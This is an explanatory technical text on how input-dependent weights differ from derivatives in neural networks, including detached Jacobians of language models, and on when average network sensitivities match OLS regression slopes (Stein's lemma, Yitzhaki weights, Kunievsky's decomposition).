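The sensitivity of f(x) = x² is 2x, but the function can also be written as a coefficient of x times the input x. At x = 3, the sensitivity is 6 and the coefficient is 3. Multiplying the coefficient by the input gives the correct output, 3 × 3 = 9, while multiplying the sensitivity by the input gives 18. For a small change in the input, however, the sensitivity gives the better prediction. At x = 3.1 the output is 9.61. Adding 6 × 0.1 to 9 gives 9.60, while keeping the coefficient at 3 gives 3 × 3.1 = 9.30.

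The coefficient in this example is an input-dependent weight. In general, input-dependent weights are a vector a(x) for which the output exactly equals a₁(x)x₁ + ⋯ + aₚ(x)xₚ, or a(x)x for short. Such weights exist for practically any function (with one input, f(x)/x works wherever x isn't zero). It is therefore easy to write a network as a linear formula with changing coefficients, but harder to work out what the coefficients mean.

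### The link between weights and derivatives

Differentiating f(x) = Σₖ aₖ(x)xₖ with the product rule gives

∂f/∂xⱼ = aⱼ(x) + Σₖ xₖ ∂aₖ/∂xⱼ

The first term is the rate at which the output would change if the weights stayed fixed. The sum is the part that comes from the weights changing with the input. For x², both parts equal x, so the sensitivity is twice the weight.

With two or more inputs, the weights are not unique. For example, f = x₁x₂ equals 10 at the point (2, 5). The weights (x₂, 0), which are (5, 0) at this point, reproduce that output. So do the weights (0, x₁), which are (0, 2), and the even split (x₂/2, x₁/2), which is (2.5, 1). An analyst who read (5, 0) as a pair of effects would conclude that x₂ has no effect. The sensitivities are 5 and 2, and differentiating any of the three weighted sums with the product rule gives these values.

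Weights and sensitivities coincide when the sum in the formula is zero for every input. This happens if the weights are constant near x, but it can also happen when they vary. For the sensitivities to serve as weights, the function must satisfy f(x) = J(x)x. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, this holds everywhere only if multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The length of a vector, √(x₁² + x₂²), has this property. At (3, 4) its sensitivities are 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which is the length.

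Letting the intercept vary with the input too removes this restriction. Any smooth function equals its tangent at the point of contact, so at x = 3 the formula −9 + 6x gives the right value and slope of x². The drawback is that the intercept of −9 is not attributed to any input.

### ReLU networks and their biases

A ReLU network has this tangent form built in. The same hidden units are switched on throughout a linear region, a part of the input space in which the network is exactly a straight-line (affine) function. Inside the region,

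f(x) = J(x)x + c

with the same J and the same constant c at every point. The constant comes entirely from the biases. For one hidden layer it is b(2) + W(2)D(1)b(1), the output bias plus whatever the hidden biases contribute through the active units.

The two-unit ReLU example from the discussion of interactions has no biases:

f = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Giving the first unit a bias of −1 and the second a bias of 0.25 changes the picture:

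| Input | Biases | Sensitivities J | J(x)x | Constant c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | none | (2, 2) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0.5, 1) | −1 and 0.25 | (2, 2) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1) | none | (3, 1) | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| (1.5, 1) | −1 and 0.25 | (3, 1) | 5.5 | −1.75 | 3.75 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | none | (3, 1) | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | −1 and 0.25 | (1, −1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

At the first two points, the biases shift the output without changing the sensitivities. At (0.5, 0.25), they also switch off the first unit, which changes both sensitivities. Without biases, J(x)x equals the output in every row, so the sensitivities are input-dependent weights as well as local slopes.

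Zero biases limit what a network can learn, though. Doubling the input doubles every weighted sum without switching any unit on or off, so the output doubles too. With a single input, the graph of such a network can only be two straight half-lines meeting at zero, however many layers the network has. It could not learn the rise and fall in the effect of age that McInerney and Burke found. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) recommends zero-bias networks and says the constraint doesn't reduce performance. That may be true of the gene data it discusses, but it can't be true in general. Adding an input that always equals 1 restores the biases, but it also brings back the constant, as that input's contribution.

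The constraint is more natural for images, where doubling the brightness of a noisy picture should roughly double the brightness of the cleaned one. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, studied networks that take a noisy image y and return a clean one. Without biases, the output is exactly J(y)y. The researchers split the Jacobian into its eigenvectors, which here are image patterns. The network multiplies the strength of each pattern by its eigenvalue, so it keeps patterns with eigenvalues near 1 and removes those with eigenvalues near 0. This treats the Jacobian as symmetric, which is only approximately true of a trained network. The patterns were waves that follow the contours and smooth areas of the particular image.

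The same eigenvalues also describe sensitivity. If an eigenvalue is near zero, a small change to the image along the corresponding pattern barely affects the output. Kadkhodaie and colleagues note that this holds even for a network with biases, whose whole output cannot be rebuilt from the Jacobian alone.

### Why derivative times input is not a slope

Each term of J(x)x is a sensitivity multiplied by an input, so its units differ from those of a slope. In the linear insurance model, age contributes 40 × $257, or $10,280, to the prediction for a person aged 40. A BMI of 30 contributes $10,170, and the intercept subtracts $11,939, giving a prediction of $8,511.

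An input's contribution depends on where zero is on its scale. If the analyst measures age in years above 40, the same person's age contributes nothing, the $10,280 moves into the intercept, and the slope is still $257. Standardising moves the zero of every input to its mean, so all the contributions are zero for a person who is average in every respect, but this does not mean that the inputs have no effect.

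In a curved model, the products of each sensitivity and its input may not add up to the output. For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 5), they add up to 5 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 20, twice the output. For tanh(x) at x = 3, the output is 0.995, but the curve is almost flat there. The sensitivity is 0.0099, so the product is only 0.03. The input-dependent weight is 0.995 / 3, or about 0.33. An analyst needs this weight to explain how the prediction reached 0.995, and the sensitivity to estimate the effect of a small increase in x.

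### Regression with varying coefficients

Statisticians were fitting coefficients that change long before anyone read them off a network. Fan and Zhang (2008), in *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models*, trace the idea to Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu in 1991 and an extension by Hastie and Tibshirani in 1993. The basic model is

expected outcome = a₁(U)x₁ + ⋯ + aₚ(U)xₚ

where U is a separate variable that modifies the coefficients. In studies of economic growth, for example, U can be a country's state of development, because the factors that drive growth need not matter equally in poor and rich countries. In a study of infant mortality in China, it was time.

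One way to estimate the coefficients at a value u is weighted least squares, with the most weight on observations where U is close to u. Each coefficient is therefore much like a least-squares slope for a neighbourhood of the data. It is also a true derivative, because a₁(U) does not depend on x₁ and so the extra sum in the product-rule formula is zero for x₁.

No single coefficient gives the sensitivity to U itself. Suppose U is age and charges = a₀(age) + a₁(age) × BMI. The sensitivity to BMI at age 40 is a₁(40), which the analyst can read directly from the fit, but the sensitivity to age is a₀′(age) + a₁′(age) × BMI.

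The coefficients can also fail to be unique when U is built from the inputs they multiply. Fan and Zhang describe a version in which U is a weighted sum of the inputs. The data determine its coefficients unless the expected outcome is a product of two weighted sums plus linear terms. The simplest exception is x₁x₂, because it can be read as x₁ with a coefficient of x₂ or as x₂ with a coefficient of x₁.

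### Networks that output their own coefficients

Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, let every coefficient depend on every input. A generalised linear model (GLM) sets some function of the expected outcome, such as its logarithm, equal to a weighted sum of the inputs; logistic regression is one kind. LocalGLMnet keeps the weighted sum but uses a network to produce the weights:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + β₁(x)x₁ + ⋯ + βₚ(x)xₚ

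Here g is the GLM's link function and the intercept β₀ is fixed. Apart from the intercept, the coefficients are input-dependent weights by design.

In their simulation, Richman and Wüthrich drew 100,000 observations from a rule with eight inputs:

½x₁ − ¼x₂² + ½|x₃| sin(2x₃) + ½x₄x₅ + ⅛x₅²x₆

The inputs x₇ and x₈ had no effect. On test data, LocalGLMnet's mean squared error was 1.005, compared with 0.996 for the true rule and 1.527 for a linear model. The x₁ term is linear, so its coefficient stayed close to ½, which is also its slope.

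For the other inputs, the coefficients of a perfect fit can be far from the slopes. The natural coefficient for x₂ is −¼x₂, half the true slope of −½x₂. For x₃, the signs can differ too. At x₃ = 1.2 the coefficient is 0.34 but the slope is −0.55, because the curve is above zero and falling. A small increase in x₃ from there lowers the outcome, even though the coefficient is positive.

Richman and Wüthrich therefore looked at derivatives of the coefficients. The coefficient for x₂ changed at a constant rate as x₂ changed, which correctly indicated a squared term. The coefficients for x₄ and x₅ each changed with the other input, which revealed their interaction. The coefficient for x₆ showed no interaction, even though the true slope for x₆ is ⅛x₅², because the network had represented the term ⅛x₅²x₆ through the coefficient for x₅. They explain that this term could be assigned to either input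 or split between them. The derivative of the whole prediction doesn't have this ambiguity.

They also fitted the model to 610,206 French motor insurance records, modelling the logarithm of claim frequency as the weighted sum. On test records, its improvement over a model with only an intercept was about 95% of an ordinary network's. To decide which inputs to drop, they added two columns of random numbers and measured how far the coefficients for those columns strayed from zero. The coefficients for area code and vehicle power were inside the resulting band for 97.1% and 98.1% of records. Both fell short of the 99.9% criterion for dropping an input, but dropping them slightly reduced the test error.

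Refitting was essential to that check because an input whose coefficient is zero can still affect the output by changing the other coefficients. For example, if x₁x₂ is written with weights (x₂, 0), the second coefficient is always zero, but the slope for x₂ is x₁. Richman and Wüthrich make the same point and advise refitting without the dropped inputs.

### Perfect predictions from the wrong weights

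Richman and Wüthrich warned that a network could attribute one input's effect to another by learning a coefficient such as x₂/x₁, but they saw no sign of it in their tests. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) reports serious failures in a closely related design, the interpretable mesomorphic network (IMN).

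They illustrate the problem with the rule y = x₁ + 3x₂ at the point (2, 4), where y is 14. The correct weights are 1 and 3. A network that outputs (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ and 0 as its weights gives 7 and 0 at this point, yet it predicts y exactly everywhere except at x₁ = 0. The product-rule formula still gives the correct sensitivities. The first weight changes at a rate of −3 per unit of x₁, so the sensitivity to x₁ is 7 + 2 × (−3) = 1.

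In a simulation with 2,000 training observations, the researchers compared the fitted weights with the true local slopes at one data point:

| | True value | IMN | IMN with fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Slope for x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Slope for x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The plain IMN predicted almost as well as the true rule, but judging by its weights, neither input matters. Nearly all of its prediction came from the intercept, which in an IMN varies with the input. LocalGLMnet has a fixed intercept, which prevents this and may be one reason why Richman and Wüthrich did not have the same problem.

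Hammer and colleagues also blame the IMN's training penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and so favours putting everything into a single weight. They are right about the tendency, but their example weights of 7 and 0 would not minimise the penalty. Those weights have a total size of 7, against 4 for the correct pair and 3.5 for the pair 0 and 3.5, which also gives 14. The penalty favours using the largest input because that input needs the smallest weight. When every input is below 1 in size, using only the intercept gives the lowest penalty. At (0.5, 0.5), where y is 2, the correct weights have a total size of 4, while an intercept of 2 gives the same y by itself. This would explain the result in the table if the inputs at that data point were small.

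To fix this, they add a further penalty that pulls the weights towards the derivatives. Penalising the difference directly would require differentiating a derivative at every training step, and they worry that exact derivatives pick up noise. So they create artificial points between an observation and its neighbours, apply the observation's linear formula at those points, and penalise the gap between the formula's predictions and the network's. This penalises weights that are right only at the observation itself. The penalised weights in the table are close to the true slopes, though the error is slightly higher. Prediction improved on a set of real classification problems.

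### Golden's detached Jacobian

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector called an embedding. It uses these embeddings to compute an output embedding, which determines its prediction of the next token. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) set out to write this computation as a linear formula with one matrix of weights per input token.

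Many open language models have no biases in their weighted sums, but the ordinary Jacobian still fails to reproduce their output, because they contain other operations that do not scale with the input as ReLU does. Golden rewrites each of these as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input, and then treats the matrix as a constant:

| Operation | What it computes | Held fixed | Left free to vary |
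|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | A vector divided by a measure of its size | The size | The vector |
| Gated activation, such as Swish | x × sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) | x |
| Attention | A weighted mix of information from the tokens | The mixing weights | The information being mixed |

An ordinary run of the model on a text first sets the value of everything in the "held fixed" column. A software command called detach then makes automatic differentiation treat these values as constants. This affects the derivatives but not the output. Differentiating the output embedding with respect to each token's embedding now gives the "detached" Jacobian, which contains one matrix per token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the output embedding.

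In a revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. The earlier version gave errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as expected if the formula is exact and the only error comes from rounding.

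A single Swish unit, x × sigmoid(x), shows why the frozen weight is not a sensitivity. At x = −2, sigmoid(x) is 0.119 and the output is −0.238. Freezing the sigmoid gives a weight of 0.119, which reproduces the output when multiplied by −2. But raising x to −1.9 lowers the true output to −0.247, because the sigmoid rises too. The true sensitivity at x = −2 is −0.091, so the frozen weight has the wrong sign.

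The frozen formula also does not capture the main property of normalisation, which is that doubling every entry of a vector leaves the normalised vector unchanged, because the vector's size doubles too. The true derivative reflects this, but the frozen formula predicts that the normalised vector will double. In attention, the detached Jacobian omits any effect that changing one token has on the weight the model gives to the others.

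So the tiny error confirms that Golden's software does the algebra correctly, but it can't show that the weights describe the effects of the inputs, because different weights can reproduce the output just as exactly. The gated activation in Llama 3 multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices. Golden freezes the Swish factor and leaves Zx free. Freezing Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish, and leaving Wx free, would give the same output with different weights.

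Golden says that the formula is valid only at the exact input for which it was computed. The title of the first version calls the models "locally linear", which suggests that the formula also works for nearby inputs. The revision uses a better term, "pointwise" linear. The detached Jacobian has no region throughout which it applies, unlike the Jacobian of a ReLU network without biases, which is the same throughout a linear region.

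The weights may still be informative about a single prediction. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The main output directions of its detached Jacobian correspond to words such as "most" and "first", and the main input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is". In a pilot test, Golden took the matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the processing of other texts. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrix carries some meaning beyond its original text, though Golden shows only three examples. Golden later wrote in a forum comment that the Jacobian lens, a reading tool based on average Jacobians, finds what a model represents, while the detached Jacobian finds how the model computes it.

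Golden also argues that accuracy near the input matters less for language models, because they only receive the embeddings of actual tokens, never the points in between. This reasonably answers objections about very small changes, but replacing "bridge" with "tunnel" is a large change to the input. The frozen gates and attention weights were computed for the sentence about the bridge, so getting the model's output for the tunnel requires running it again.

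## When the relationship is curved, does the average derivative still equal the regression slope?

Analysts usually average a network's sensitivities over the data to get one number per input, which they can compare with the OLS coefficient. The two numbers match when the relationship is linear but can differ a lot when it is curved, even if the network has learned the curve perfectly.

To keep training problems out of the comparison, suppose the network's output equals g(x), the average outcome among cases with input x, and there is so much data that sampling error disappears. The average sensitivity is then E[g′(X)], where E means the average over the distribution of inputs. The OLS slope is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X), which is also an average of g′, even though the formula contains no derivative. The two averages differ only in how they weight the inputs.

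### Stein's lemma

For normally distributed (Gaussian) inputs, the weights are the same, so the average derivative equals the regression slope for any smooth curve. This is Stein's lemma, which takes a few lines to prove in one dimension.

Let X be standard normal, with mean 0, variance 1 and density φ(x). The density is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so its derivative is φ′(x) = −xφ(x). Then

Cov(X, g(X)) = ∫ x g(x) φ(x) dx
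= −∫ g(x) φ′(x) dx
= ∫ g′(x) φ(x) dx
= E[g′(X)]

The third line uses integration by parts, which requires g(x)φ(x) to approach zero as x goes to ±∞. This holds unless g grows extremely fast. Because X has variance 1, the covariance equals the OLS slope. If the variance is σ² instead, the same steps give Cov(X, g(X)) = σ² E[g′(X)], and dividing by σ² again gives a slope of E[g′(X)].

Corners in the curve don't break the equality between the average derivative and the regression slope. For g(x) = ReLU(x), the slope is 1 for half the inputs and 0 for the other half, so the average derivative is 0.5. The OLS slope is the average of x² over all inputs, with negative inputs counted as zero, which is also 0.5.

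With several jointly normal inputs and covariance matrix Σ, the lemma becomes

Cov(X, g(X)) = Σ E[∇g(X)]

where ∇g is the list of partial derivatives. The OLS slopes are Σ⁻¹ Cov(X, g(X)), so they equal the average gradient. Correlation between the inputs makes no difference. Suppose two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and the outcome is x₁³. Its covariances with the inputs are 3 and 1.5, so a separate regression on x₂ would give x₂ a slope of 1.5. The joint regression gives slopes of 3 and 0, which are the average derivatives. The inputs could equally be a language model's hidden states, provided those were jointly normal.

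### Three curves

| Outcome | Distribution of X | Average derivative | OLS slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| X³ | Standard normal | 3 | 3 |
| X³ | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| X² | Exponential with mean 1 | 2 | 4 |

The derivative of X³ is 3X². For a standard normal input, its average is 3 × 1 = 3. The OLS slope is E[X⁴] / E[X²] = 3 / 1 = 3, which equals the average derivative, as the lemma implies.

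For the same curve with a uniform input, E[X²] is 1/3 and E[X⁴] is 1/5, so the average derivative is 3 × 1/3 = 1 and the OLS slope is (1/5) / (1/3) = 0.6.

For the exponential input, the average derivative E[2X] is 2. The covariance of X and X² is E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 6 − 2 = 4, and the variance of X is 1, so the OLS slope is 4. The slope is therefore twice the average derivative of a network that fits X² perfectly, even with no noise and unlimited data.

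### Yitzhaki's weights

Any two data points with different inputs define a slope, the difference in outcome divided by the difference in input. *Theil Interpretation of Regression* (Heckman, 2023) gives a formula from 1950 in which the OLS slope is a weighted average of all these pairwise slopes, with weights proportional to the squared distance between the inputs.

Take three points on the curve y = x², at x = 0, 1 and 3. The slope is 1 between the first two points, 4 between the last two and 3 between the outer two. The OLS slope is the average of these slopes weighted by the squared distances in x, which are 1, 4 and 9, so it equals (1 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 9 × 3) / 14, or about 3.14. The outer pair's slope is an average of the other two, with one part of the first and two parts of the second. Splitting the outer pair's weight of 9/14 in that ratio gives total weights of 4/14 on the segment from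 0 to 1 and 10/14 on the segment from 1 to 3. Yitzhaki (1996) gave the result in this form in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, with the OLS slope as a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring sample points.

As the points fill in, the segments shrink and their slopes become derivatives. The OLS slope is then the integral of g′(t) w(t) over all input values t, with

w(t) = E[X − μ | X > t] × P(X > t) / Var(X)

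where μ is the mean of X. To see where this comes from, make the curve slightly steeper at t alone. Every outcome above t rises by the same small amount, and every outcome below t stays put. The fitted line responds more if the observations above t are numerous and lie far above the mean, and the numerator multiplies those two quantities.

The weights are never negative and they integrate to 1. They are zero at the edges of the data and largest at the mean. (Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Revised Yitzhaki*, derive the formula but state that the weights keep rising with t, which is a slip. Above the mean they fall.)

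For the uniform input, the numerator is the integral of u/2 from t to 1, or (1 − t²)/4. Dividing by the variance of 1/3 gives

w(t) = 3(1 − t²)/4

The integral of 3t² × 3(1 − t²)/4 from −1 to 1 is (9/4)(2/3 − 2/5) = 0.6, the OLS slope. The other two cases work the same way:

| Distribution of X | Density | OLS weight | Weight divided by density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | φ(t) | φ(t) | 1 |
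| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 3(1 − t²)/4 | 1.5(1 − t²) |
| Exponential with mean 1 | e^(−t) | t e^(−t) | t |

The average sensitivity weights each input value by its density, so the last column shows how much weight an observation gets in OLS relative to its weight in that average. With uniform inputs, observations near the centre get 1.5 times the weight, and those at the ends, where X³ is steepest, get almost none. The OLS slope is therefore below the average sensitivity. With exponential inputs, an observation at t = 3 gets three times the weight and one at t = 0.1 gets a tenth. X² gets steeper to the right, so the OLS slope is above the average sensitivity.

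Yitzhaki was concerned with a skewed input, household income. Economists had regressed spending on income to learn how much of an extra dollar people spend on each good, and Yitzhaki argued that high-income groups largely determine the answer. If incomes were exponentially distributed, the 14% of people with more than twice the mean income would carry 41% of the weight. An analyst who wants the slope for a typical household would do better with the average sensitivity, or with other weights chosen on purpose. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024) suggests choosing the weights first, then estimating the whole derivative function flexibly and averaging it with those weights. A trained network's sensitivities can serve as that derivative function.

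The normal distribution is the only one whose weights equal its density. They match only if the density satisfies φ′(t) = −(t − μ)φ(t)/σ², whose solution is the normal density. *Residualised Treatment Intensity and the Estimation of Average Partial Effects* (Schäper, 2025) therefore states Stein's lemma as an "if and only if". This must mean agreement for every possible curve, because the OLS slope and the average derivative can agree on particular curves under weaker conditions. For a straight line, any weights give the same answer. For X², a symmetric distribution is enough, because the OLS slope exceeds the average derivative by the third central moment divided by the variance (2 / 1 = 2 in the exponential case), and symmetry makes that moment zero. For X³ with a distribution symmetric around zero, the ratio of the OLS slope to the average derivative is the kurtosis, E[X⁴] / E[X²]², divided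 by 3. The normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which gives a ratio of 1, and the uniform has a kurtosis of 1.8, which gives the ratio of 0.6.

### Several inputs

With more than one input, the weights are no longer the only source of disagreement. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, extends Yitzhaki's result to a regression with control variables. Let X be the input of interest, Z the other inputs, and g(x, z) the average outcome at given values of both. The extension depends on how X is related to Z, and four quantities describe it:

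- Δ(Z) is the true average of X given Z, minus the best straight-line prediction of X from Z.
- D is the variance of Δ(Z). It is zero if X depends linearly on the other inputs.
- V is the variance of X that remains once Z is known, averaged over Z.
- W is a weighted average of the derivatives ∂g/∂x. At each value of Z it uses Yitzhaki's weights for the distribution of X at that value, and values of Z where X varies more count for more.

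Kunievsky's proposition is that the OLS slope for X equals

β = W × V/(V + D) + Cov(Y, Δ(Z))/(V + D)

(The printed definition of W subtracts the overall mean of X inside the weights. The proof uses the mean of X given Z, which is the correct version.)

The proof begins with the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, by which the slope for X equals the slope from a simple regression of Y on the residual from a linear regression of X on Z. This residual is the sum of two uncorrelated parts. The first, with variance V, is the variation in X that no function of Z can predict. The second, Δ(Z), has variance D and is the variation that a nonlinear function of Z could predict but the linear regression misses. The first part produces the W term, by the same argument as in one dimension.

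If X depends linearly on Z, then D and Δ are zero and the slope is W. Otherwise the factor V/(V + D) shrinks the contribution of the derivatives, because OLS divides by variation in X that includes Δ(Z). Kunievsky compares this to measurement error in an input, which also pulls a slope towards zero. The last term is a bias that resembles the bias from leaving out a variable. The regression omits Δ(Z), a function of the other inputs, so the slope on X includes any changes in the outcome that accompany Δ(Z).

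For example, let Z be standard normal and let X be Z² plus standard normal noise. The best straight-line prediction of X from Z is flat, so Δ(Z) = Z² − 1, D = 2 and V = 1. W equals the plain average derivative here because the noise in X is normal with constant variance.

| Average outcome | Average derivative for X | After shrinkage | Bias | OLS slope for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
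| X + Z² | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Z² | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the first row the outcome is linear, so the shrinkage and the bias cancel and OLS is right. In the last row X has no effect on the outcome once Z is known, yet its OLS slope is 0.67. A network that had learned the rule would have zero sensitivity to X everywhere, and an analyst who treated the regression as the reference would wrongly conclude that the network was inaccurate.

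Kunievsky simulated similar cases with a million observations each. In one, the control variable was uniform from 0 to 5, the input followed the sine of the control, and the outcome depended on the control alone. The correct slope for the input was zero, but OLS gave −0.512. In another, the input followed the exponential of the control, and the average outcome was the input plus that same exponential. The correct slope was 1, but OLS gave 1.997. Only 0.003 of that 1.997 came from the derivatives, and the rest was bias.

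An analyst should therefore first check whether X depends linearly on Z, although people usually worry about whether the outcome is linear in the controls. If X depends linearly on Z, the OLS slope is a weighted average of the right derivatives, however curved the outcome is. This condition holds for jointly normal inputs and, more generally, for elliptical distributions. It also holds if the controls are categories and the regression has a separate term for every combination of them. It often fails in practice. In Kunievsky's example, a study of children's schooling uses parents' income as the input and parents' education as the control, and the condition fails because average income rises roughly exponentially with years of education.

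Even with the bias gone, W may not equal the average sensitivity, because of how it weights different values of Z. *Empirical Decomposition of the IV-OLS Gap with Heterogeneous and Nonlinear Effects* (Ishimaru, 2021) separates the calculation into a slope for each value of the controls and an average of those slopes. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and the outcome is a straight line in each. The slope is 1 in the group where X has variance 4, and 2 in the group where X has variance 1. A regression with a term for group membership weights the slopes by these variances and gives (4 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 1.2, while the average sensitivity is 1.5. The gap comes from the interaction between X and group, so it can arise when the outcome is linear in X within each group, even if X is normal in both. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018)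 proposes a target that weights each group by its size, which would be 1.5 here.

### The right direction at the wrong scale

Analysts often care less about the size of the slopes than about their ratios, for example whether one input matters twice as much as another. For one class of curves, OLS gets the ratios right under weaker conditions. In a single-index model the average outcome is

f(α₁x₁ + ⋯ + αₚxₚ)

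so the inputs act only through one weighted sum, the index, and f can be any curve. The sensitivity to input j is αⱼ f′(index). It varies from point to point, but the ratio between any two sensitivities stays at αᵢ/αⱼ. A network with one hidden unit is a single-index model, and so is logistic regression.

Brillinger's theorem states that with jointly normal inputs the OLS slopes converge to λα, the correct coefficients multiplied by one common factor. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, give a short proof. Each input can be split into a multiple of the index plus a remainder uncorrelated with the index. For normal variables uncorrelated means independent, so the remainder has no relation to the outcome and drops out of the covariance. Only the multiple of the index is left, which gives

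λ = Cov(f(index), index) / Var(index)

By Stein's lemma, λ is the average of f′. The formula for λ also holds when f has jumps, which an average derivative would miss. Therefore, if the inputs are normal and a yes-or-no outcome follows a logistic model, ordinary linear regression gives slopes in the same ratios as the logistic coefficients.

The theorem is useless if λ is zero. This happens when the inputs have mean zero and f is symmetric, like the square of the index, because the rising and falling halves cancel. Balabdaoui and Thanei tested what happens near this case, using ten inputs and the curve kz⁴ + z³/k, where z is the index. If the index has variance 1, λ is 3/k, so a larger k leaves less signal for OLS. Their estimates of the direction were good for small k and got worse as k grew. For a symmetric f, the average sensitivities would be just as uninformative, but the individual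 sensitivities would show the pattern clearly.

OLS can recover the direction without normal inputs. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski, 2016) notes that elliptical inputs are enough, and traces the estimator to a 1983 paper by Brillinger. But when the inputs have heavier tails than the normal, λ is generally not the average of f′, so the OLS slopes have the right ratios but the wrong size.

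Dixon, Polson and Goicoechea (2022), in *Deep Partial Least Squares for Empirical Asset Pricing*, apply this theorem to neural networks. They compress the inputs by a linear method, train a network on the result, and expect the linear coefficients to match the network's first-layer weights, up to scale, if the inputs are normal. This is correct when each output depends on a single index, but it does not extend to a first layer with several units feeding one output. The two-unit network from earlier, f = 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂), with independent standard normal inputs, is a counterexample. Both activation slopes average 0.48, so the average sensitivities and the OLS slopes are 1.44 and 0.48. Their 3 to 1 ratio matches neither hidden unit's weights, which are (1, 1) and (1, −1), because OLS recovers the average gradient, which is a mixture of the two units.

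Dixon and colleagues are right to be careful about normality, because their own data are far from normal. Among the American companies in their sample for February 2013, the volatility of cash flow had a skewness of 7.76 and an excess kurtosis of 86.37. Both would be zero for a normal distribution. With inputs like these, there is little reason to expect OLS slopes and average sensitivities to match when the relationship is curved.

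### Making least squares target the average

An analyst can also change the regression so that it estimates the average derivative. Schäper's method, called R-OLS, does so by residualising the input of interest, which means subtracting the part that the other inputs predict. The method assumes

X = r(Z) + ν

where r can be any function and ν is noise independent of Z. The analyst estimates r with a flexible model such as a neural network, subtracts its predictions from X, and regresses Y on what remains. In the population the slope is E[νY] / E[ν²]. If ν is normal, this slope equals the average of ∂g/∂x, which econometricians call the average partial effect.

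Stein's lemma explains why. At any fixed value of Z, X is normal with a variance that doesn't depend on Z, so the lemma applies. Averaging over Z then gives the result for any curve g. In the terms of Kunievsky's proposition, the flexible model captures the curved part Δ(Z), which removes both the shrinkage and the bias. Kunievsky suggests a similar fix, which is to add an estimate of the average of X given Z to the regression as an extra control.

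Schäper also works out which parts of the normality assumption are necessary for each form of g. If g is linear in X, the noise only needs a mean of zero. If g is quadratic, the noise must also have a third moment of zero, as any symmetric distribution does. If g is cubic, the noise must also have a kurtosis of 3. These are the skewness and kurtosis conditions that failed for the exponential and uniform inputs above. Residualising cannot correct these failures, because R-OLS is the same as OLS when there are no other inputs. It would still return 0.6 for X³ with uniform inputs.

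One of Schäper's simulations has Z uniform from 0 to 2, X = e^Z plus standard normal noise, and Y = 2(X + X²) + Z³ plus noise. The average partial effect is 2 + 4E[X], or about 14.8. An ordinary regression of Y on X and Z would converge to 17.5, because shrinkage lowers the 14.8 to 12.4 and the bias adds 5.1. R-OLS has the right target, but it depends on the quality of the first step. Schäper randomly varied the networks' training time over 200 runs, and the R-OLS estimates were biased in runs where the residuals still correlated with Z.

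Also subtracting from the outcome Y its prediction based on Z, as in double machine learning, made the estimates much more robust. Prediction errors then affect the slope only through products, either the error for X times the error for Y or the error for X squared, which are very small when the errors are small. For someone checking a network's average sensitivity, this doubly residualised slope is a fairer benchmark than the ordinary slope because it has the same target as the average sensitivity if ν is normal. However, it is not independent evidence if the same type of poorly trained network supplies every prediction.

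### Reading a disagreement

If an accurate network's average sensitivity to an input differs from the OLS slope for that input by more than sampling error could explain, the relationship must be curved or contain an interaction effect. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so every weighting gives the same average. An inaccurate network may produce such a gap even when the relationship is linear.

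A second regression helps to tell these apart. Regress the network's predictions on the same inputs, in place of the observed outcomes. A network that has learned the true curve should give the same slopes as the outcomes do. Any difference between the two sets of slopes is a linear trend in the network's errors, which an accurate network would not have. The table applies this check to three possible networks, when the true curve is x³ and the inputs are uniform from −1 to 1:

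| Network's output | Average sensitivity | OLS slope of its predictions | OLS slope of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6x | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6x³ | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

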